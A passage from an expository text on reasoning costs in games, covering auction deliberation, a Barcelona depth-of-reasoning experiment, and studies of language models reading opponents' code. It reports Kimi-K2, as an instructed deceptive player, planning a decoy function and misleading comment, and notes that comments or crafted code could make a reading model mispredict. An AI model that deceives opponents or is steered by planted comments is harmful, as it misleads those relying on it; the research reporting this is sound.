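| Withdraw | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bid without computing | 2.10 | 0.90 | 0.15 |
| Work out his own value first | 8.50 | 2.50 | −1.25 |
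| Work out Ana's value first | 8.10 | 2.90 | −0.35 |

Ben does best to start with Ana's problem when p is between 0.5 and 0.9. He wins the warehouse in the same cases as when he starts with his own problem, but he often avoids planning for a warehouse he cannot win. Below 0.5, he would usually have to solve both problems. Above 0.9, Ana is so likely to outbid him that he might as well bid without solving either problem, since he pays nothing if he loses.

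Ana's problem must also cost Ben less to solve than his own. If working out her value cost him 2, starting with it would cost 2 + 2(1 − p) on average, which is never less than 2.

A player might prefer that a rival never start computing. *Strategic Implications of Uncertainty Over One's Own Private Value in Auctions* uses this preference to explain sniping, the flurry of bids just before an auction's deadline. An early high bid could prompt an uninformed bidder to work out what the item is worth to him, so the others wait until he has no time to do so.

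### How often it happens

The theorems show only that some auctions have such equilibria. To find out whether they arise in realistic problems, Larson and Sandholm built performance profiles from a factory-scheduling benchmark and from the records of a dispatch centre with 15 trucks and 300 deliveries. They then used software to compute all the equilibria of auctions in which two firms compete for a contract and the lower bidder wins.

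A firm never computed on its rival's problem if it paid the same for a step on either problem. This held for every cost and reserve price tested, even when the two firms had different costs. Strategic deliberation, or computing on a rival's problem, appeared when the rival's problem was cheaper. In one series of scheduling auctions, firm 1 paid 100 units for a step on its own problem. As long as a step on the rival's problem cost it 97 or more, both firms worked only on their own problems. Below 97, firm 1 started with the rival's problem in the only equilibrium.

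Even without strategic deliberation, a firm's best choice depended on the other's. At some computing costs, each firm did best to compute only if the other did not, as in the game of Chicken. There were then three equilibria: only firm 1 computed, only firm 2 computed, or both randomised.

The software could handle only two steps of computation per firm, with results coarsely rounded. Larson and Sandholm therefore caution that strategic deliberation might still occur at equal costs if firms could compute for longer.

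Larson and Sandholm consider it wasteful for bidders to compute on rivals' problems, because this work doesn't improve anybody's routes or schedules. In *Miscomputing Ratio*, they show that selfish choices about computing can make the outcome of a Vickrey auction arbitrarily worse than the best possible one, though a designer can reduce the loss by setting computing costs carefully. An auctioneer cannot easily prevent the problem by changing the rules. *Strategic Deliberation and Truthful Revelation* proves that no auction whose outcome depends on the bidders' strategies can do three things at once: leave the computing to the bidders, keep them from computing on each other's problems in equilibrium, and ensure that their behaviour never leads a rival to rule out their true values.

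Bidders also have to decide when to stop investigating their own prospects. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) calculates the stopping point for a takeover auction in which a company is worth the same to both bidders but neither knows how much. If the rival always has one signal about the company's value, the best number of signals for a bidder to buy falls in steps from five to one as the price per signal rises.

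### How far people think about each other

These calculations assume that agents know how useful each further step is likely to be. But people thinking about an opponent usually don't know what they haven't thought of yet. In *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, Alaoui and Penta (2016) model a player who thinks one step ahead at a time.

The experiment uses a variation on a game by Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein. Two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names one less than the opponent gets 20 extra tokens. If both name the same number, each gets 10 extra. A player who ignores the opponent names 20. The best reply to 20 is 19, the best reply to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, which is the best reply to itself.

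Let c(k) be the mental cost of the k-th step of this reasoning and v(k) its value. The player keeps going as long as the next step costs no more than it is worth, and stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k + 1) > v(k + 1).

The value of another step of reasoning depends only on the game's payoffs, and the effort it takes depends on the player's ability. Each step need not take more effort than the last, since a player who notices the pattern after two or three steps can follow it to 11 with hardly any more effort.

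For some applications, Alaoui and Penta set v(k) equal to the most a player could gain by changing their current choice, considering every choice the opponent could make. With a bonus of 20 tokens, a player whose current choice is 20 could gain at most 18 tokens, by switching to 18 against an opponent who says 19. With a bonus of 80 tokens, the player could gain up to 78. If the player would give up 50 tokens to avoid the first step of reasoning, that step is worth taking only for the larger bonus.

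Players sometimes act on fewer steps of reasoning than they can work out. A player who can reason k steps and expects the opponent to act on m steps will act on k or m + 1, whichever is smaller. For example, a player who has worked out four steps could say 16, but does better to say 18 if the opponent is likely to say 19. Beliefs about an opponent's ability therefore matter as well as the stakes.

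### The experiment in Barcelona

Alaoui and Penta tested the model on 120 undergraduates at Universitat Pompeu Fabra. They divided 60 by field of study, into "math and sciences" and "humanities". The other 60 took a test of three logic puzzles and learned whether their score was "high" or "low". The researchers meant the labels to change students' beliefs about their opponents, not to measure ability. They pooled the math and sciences students with the high scorers, and the humanities students with the low scorers.

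Each student played six versions of the game twice, against a new anonymous opponent each time, and saw no results until the end. The bonus for naming one less than the opponent was either 20 or 80 tokens, at five euro cents a token. The opponent came from the student's own group or from the other one. In a third condition, the student played against a number that somebody in the other group had chosen against a member of that same group. These were the average choices in the 2014 working paper:

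| Opponent | Math or high: bonus 20 | Math or high: bonus 80 | Humanities or low: bonus 20 | Humanities or low: bonus 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own group | 17.3 | 16.8 | 16.9 | 15.6 |
| Other group | 17.7 | 17.1 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Other group, playing among themselves | 18.0 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 15.5 |

The larger bonus lowered the average in all six comparisons, by between 0.5 and 1.4, and every difference was significant at the 1 per cent level in a test of paired choices. The students had no feedback to learn from, and a regression showed no effect of the round in which they played.

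Changing the opponent made less difference. With the small bonus, math students and high scorers named higher numbers against the other group, as the model predicts for players who expect an opponent to reason less. The rise from 17.3 to 17.7 was significant only at the 10 per cent level, but the rise to 18.0 in the third condition was significant at the 1 per cent level. The other group's choices did not change significantly with the opponent.

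With the large bonus, the predicted pattern disappeared. The only significant difference, from 17.1 to 16.9, was in the opposite direction from the prediction. Alaoui and Penta suggest that once enough money was at stake, math students and high scorers expected the others to reason as well as they did. This explanation fits the model, but they proposed it after seeing the results.

Naming 11, the number reached by reasoning all the way to the equilibrium, earned less than any other number in nearly every condition, and the best choices were 17 and 18.

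### Other explanations

The larger bonus could lower people's choices without making them think further. Suppose a student expects the opponent to say 20 with probability 0.35, 19 with probability 0.45 and 18 with probability 0.20. With a bonus of 20, saying 19 earns 30.5 tokens on average and saying 18 earns 29. With a bonus of 80, saying 19 earns 51.5 on average and saying 18 earns 56. The student's best choice drops from 19 to 18 although the student's beliefs are the same.

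The six conditions also raised the bonus for both players at once, so a student who had already thought far enough might have named a lower number only because the opponent now had more reason to think.

Low numbers also don't necessarily show deep reasoning. Humanities students and low scorers named lower numbers than the other group in every condition. With the large bonus, their average was about 15.5, the same as the average of random picks from 11 to 20. Their most common choices were 18 and 17, so they were not all guessing, but some of them may have picked the lowest numbers carelessly.

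Alaoui and Penta also applied the model to experiments that Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt published in 2001. In one, two players each claimed an amount between 180 and 300. Both received the lower claim, and whoever had claimed more also paid the other a penalty. The only equilibrium is for both to claim 180, whatever the size of the penalty. When the penalty was 180, about 80 per cent of the claims were near 180, but when it was 5, about 80 per cent were near 300. More thinking at higher stakes would explain the difference, but so would a single step of reasoning, because, as Alaoui and Penta note, the best reply to an opponent who claims at random is 290 with the small penalty and 180 with the large one.

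Another of these experiments tested whether the level of the payoffs matters by adding 300 to every payoff. In this model the addition should not affect thinking, because the value of a step depends only on differences between payoffs, but it matters a great deal in Fortnow's model of discounted computation. Subjects in one role hardly changed their choices, with 68 per cent choosing the most popular action under the original payoffs and 64 per cent under the higher ones. But the share of their opponents who chose their own more popular action rose from 68 to 84 per cent.

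To test their model's numerical predictions, Alaoui and Penta assumed two types of player and used data from one version of matching pennies to estimate that 32 per cent were the less able type. The model then predicted that, in another version, 100 per cent of players on one side and 84 per cent on the other would choose particular actions. Goeree and Holt had observed 98 and 80 per cent. These results support the model, but they come from existing data and depend on further assumptions about where players start reasoning and what they believe.

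Later work has more often extended the model than repeated the Barcelona experiment. *Cognitive sophistication and deliberation times* keeps the prediction that higher stakes lead to more steps and links the number of steps to how long people take to decide.

Alaoui and Penta (2022), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis in Reasoning*, ask which properties a person's reasoning must have for a comparison of costs and benefits to describe when that reasoning stops. They do not claim that people consciously make this comparison before each thought. In the working-paper version, they call the necessary properties weak and intuitive. The description therefore fits many kinds of reasoning but, as in machine games, the right costs can explain almost any single choice. Only changes in behaviour, such as less reasoning when the stakes rise, can count against the description. Choking under pressure looks like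 an example, and Alaoui and Penta list it among the patterns that a cost-benefit account does not seem to fit.

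## Language models that write and read the programs

Text comparison, simulation and proof search can all fail to produce a prediction. A large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text and code, can instead read a program roughly as a programmer would and estimate what it will do. The estimate doesn't require matching text, a full run or a proof, but it isn't guaranteed to be right.

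In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested how well language models read strategies and what programs they write when they play each other. "Open-source game" is another name for a program game.

### Predicting a strategy from its code

Their benchmark, SPARC, contains 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, taken from Axelrod, a public Python library. The programs are 23 to 278 lines long, and 85 of them use randomness. A model receives the source code and predicts whether the strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each strategy to find the right answer.

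Most of the models answered in two ways, once with an immediate "yes" or "no" and once after writing out their reasoning. To find out whether the models relied on telling names such as "TitForTat", Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also removed the comments and replaced the class names, and in a further version replaced every name with a meaningless string. These are some of the accuracies:

| Model | Original code, immediate answer | Original code, reasoning first | All names replaced, immediate answer | All names replaced, reasoning first |
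|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 40.2% | 79.7% | 41.5% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 60.2% | 82.2% | 60.6% | 68.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81.7% | 86.3% | 72.2% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 85.1% | 78.0% | 83.8% |

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, always reasons before it answers. It scored 87.6 per cent on the original code, 88.0 per cent with only the class names replaced and 84.2 per cent with all names replaced. When Mistral Small answered immediately, it was less accurate than always giving the more common answer, which would be right at least half the time.

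Ten models answered both with and without reasoning first, and reasoning raised their average accuracy on the original code from 65 to 83 per cent. Replacing all the names in the code then lowered it to 76 per cent. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call this effect minor, but GPT-4.1 Nano lost 13 points. Renaming is also a way to hide that doesn't slow the program down, whereas a program that delays its action to defeat a simulator has to spend that time itself.

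The models were significantly less accurate on strategies that use randomness. Part of the difficulty comes from the question, because if the correct answer is taken from a single run, even a model that understands the program perfectly will be wrong about many such strategies. For example, a strategy that cooperates with probability 90 per cent in each round has a 35 per cent chance of never defecting in ten rounds.

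### Reading between matches and during them

In the main experiment, the language model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both players. Each of ten runs had ten stages, and at every stage both players submitted a new Python program. The programs then played either ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma or the Coin Game, in which two players move around a small grid and collect red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

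Before writing a program, Kimi-K2 receives the opponent's program from the previous stage. During the match, the submitted program receives the opponent's current code, but it can analyse that code only with ordinary Python instructions, such as a search for certain words. It cannot consult the language model, so its analysis of the current code is cruder than Kimi-K2's analysis of the earlier version.

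Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that programs used their opponents' text most at the first stage, after which this use dropped sharply. Kimi-K2 still adapted to its opponents between matches. GPT-4o classified only 9.9 per cent of the programs from later stages as having no link to the opponent's previous program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs also became simpler and moved towards variants of tit for tat.

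Over ten rounds, a program can respond to what its opponent does, so it has less to gain from analysing the opponent's code than it would in a single round, where there are no earlier moves to respond to. This is a likelier explanation than an incentive to save computation, because reading code did not reduce any player's score.

The instructions gave each player one of three aims: to maximise its score, to do so cooperatively and without deception, or to do so with deception where that helped. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report the average payoffs for each pairing, but not how often matches ended in mutual cooperation, exploitation or mutual defection. All three types did best against cooperative players. The score-maximising and deceptive players exploited the cooperative players moderately, but the deceptive players did not score much more than their opponents.

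A simulation then used these payoffs to model populations in which types with above-average scores spread. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both an all-cooperative and an all-deceptive population were stable. Since one language model, Kimi-K2, wrote all the programs, these results may reflect that model more than the games.

### A forecast with the coins swapped

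Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner print one program in full, which Kimi-K2 submitted as a deceptive player at the ninth stage of a Coin Game. Kimi-K2 had studied the opponent's last program and concluded that it normally heads for the red coin, the opponent's own colour. Kimi-K2 planned to simulate the opponent's reply to every possible move and pick the move with the best result. It also planned to disguise this with a decoy function and a comment that described the program as a slightly improved greedy rule.

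The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comment, and its forecast is wrong. Judging by the variable names, the line that simulates the opponent passes the two coins in the wrong order. On a three-by-three grid, the simulated opponent then heads for the blue coin in nearly every position, whereas Kimi-K2's analysis had it heading for the red one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner present the program as an interesting case of one player simulating another and do not mention the mistake. The program never crashes or times out, so its output does not reveal the error.

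### Cooperation between similar programs

In a smaller experiment, DeepSeek-V3 wrote programs that were supposed to cooperate with opponents whose code looked similar to their own. The instructions suggested simple methods, such as counting how often the words "cooperate" and "defect" appear. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5 per cent of their moves. After a round in which both had cooperated, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases.

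DeepSeek-V3 wrote the two programs in each match separately, so CliqueBot would probably have defected throughout. But the instructions also suggested tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive, and two tit-for-tat programs cooperate in every round without reading each other's code. The result therefore doesn't show that the programs recognised each other.

They also did not meet any opponent that was trying to exploit them. One suggested rule was to treat a program of fewer than five lines as simple and perhaps cooperate with it, but this rule would also cover DefectBot, which needs only one line.

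### Writing a reply to the other agent's code

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use o4-mini as what they call an approximate interpreter. Their starting point is that agents built from neural networks cannot usefully read each other. A network may have millions of parameters, and two networks with very different parameters can behave alike. Lin and colleagues therefore write each agent's strategy as a program and improve the two programs in turn:

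1. The language model receives one agent's program and writes a reply for the other agent.
2. The reply runs in an isolated test environment. If it crashes, the model receives the error message.
3. The two programs play several episodes, and the model receives a record of the moves and payoffs.
4. The model revises the reply several times, and then the agents switch roles.
5. At the end, the procedure returns the pair of programs with the highest total payoff.

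The agents had the same interests in every task. In the Climbing Game, for example, each agent chooses one of three actions. They each earn 11 if both choose the first, but each lose 30 if one chooses the first and the other the second. The procedure found the best pair of actions almost immediately in this game and two similar ones.

The procedure did less well in a foraging task on a five-by-five grid, where the agents had to pick up each piece of food together. Some episodes came close to the best result, but the average fluctuated and fell in the later revisions. The procedure returned the programs from the 16th revision.

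The matrix games are weak evidence that reading the other agent's code helped, because a model can find the best pair of actions from the payoff table alone. Lin and colleagues report no comparison in which the model could not see that code.

The finished programs do not receive each other's code either. In the Climbing Game, both play the first action. This works when both agents receive the same payoff, but in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the best reply to a program that doesn't read its opponent's code is to defect. An accurate version of this procedure would therefore end in mutual defection.

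In one of the Climbing Game programs, the agent uses a comment to ask the other agent to keep playing the same action. A simulator skips comments, but a language model reads them, so they can influence its prediction. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector could include the same comment to mislead the other agent. Lin and colleagues restrict the direct exchange of code to settings without an incentive to deceive, or to zero-sum games in which a system plays itself.

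### What limited the reading

Neither study varies how much computation a player may use to read its opponent's code, or deducts anything from the player's payoff for reading it. In their population experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner capped each query to Kimi-K2 at 3,500 tokens, which are words or parts of words. They don't state a time limit for the submitted programs or a rule for programs that crash or never halt. Lin and colleagues leave a gap in their results where a program failed to run.

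The experiments therefore cannot show how much payoff a player would give up before it stopped reading, or whether a defector could protect itself in a match by submitting longer or more confusing code. SPARC comes closest, since it compares immediate answers with reasoned ones, and clear names in the code with meaningless ones. But no payoff depended on those answers, and no opponent had chosen the code to mislead the reader.

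In *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026), five language models wrote programs to beat 20 fixed opponents in four games. The models saw either only the rules, a reconstruction of the opponent's program based on its behaviour, or the program's true code. Every model's win rate rose in that order, and weaker models gained more from the extra information.

Rahmani and colleagues varied reasoning effort in another test, where models had to reconstruct a hidden program by watching it play. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference between the actions of the real and the reconstructed program fell from 0.12 to 0.08 when GPT-5.5 reasoned with high instead of low effort. The most active models used up their 30 steps before submitting an answer in 68 to 74 per cent of rounds. More computation thus improves inference from behaviour, but the test doesn't show how much it would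 help a model that already has the code.

### Wrong answers instead of missing ones

A timed FairBot that runs out of steps has no answer, so it plays its default. A language model nearly always gives an answer, even if it has not worked out what the program does, and a wrong answer looks just like a right one. Suppose a program consults a language model and copies the action it predicts. With the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, and the inspecting player's payoff first, the two kinds of failure compare as follows:

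| Opponent | Timed FairBot finds no answer and defects | Language model gives the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
| Defects | 1, 1 | 0, 4 |

No default protects a reader that mistakes a defector for a cooperator, because it never reaches the default.

Players would still have an incentive to cooperate if the model made occasional random mistakes. If it misreads any opponent with probability q, a cooperator earns 3 − 3q on average and a defector earns 1 + 3q, so cooperating is better as long as q is below one third. The error rate of o4-mini on SPARC with the class names replaced is 12 per cent, and at that rate a cooperator earns 2.64 and a defector 1.36. But an author who can test programs on the same model may find a defector that the model always misreads, and earn 4.

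Language models can also judge that a program never halts. No finite run can show this, as *CWM* (2025), a paper on a language model for code, points out. In *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026) asked five models whether each of 2,328 C programs halts on every input. With repeated sampling, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than all but the best specialised verification tool, although the models did worse on longer programs.

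The models could also answer "unknown", but GPT-5 did so only 0.5 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 0.3 per cent. Under the scoring rules, which come from a software verification contest, a correct "halts" earns 2 points, a wrong one loses 32, and "unknown" earns 0. Answering "halts" therefore has a higher expected score than "unknown" only if it is more than 94 per cent likely to be correct.

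Sultan and colleagues sampled ten answers for each program and recorded "unknown" whenever the answers disagreed about whether it halts. For the model Qwen3-32B, this raised the share of unknowns from 2 to 23 per cent and the total score from 225 to 2,895. A program that uses a language model to read its opponent could likewise defect whenever the answers differ. This would take ten readings instead of one, and the program would still cooperate with a defector if the model mistook it for a cooperator all ten times.

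Checking the reasoning gives better protection. Duclaux and colleagues note that Lean can check a generated proof independently. Sultan and colleagues required a model that answered that a program never halts to describe an endless path through the program, and separate software checked the description. GPT-5 supplied a valid description for only 41 per cent of the nonhalting programs it had classified correctly. A player who acted only on verified answers would have had to treat the other 59 per cent as undecided.
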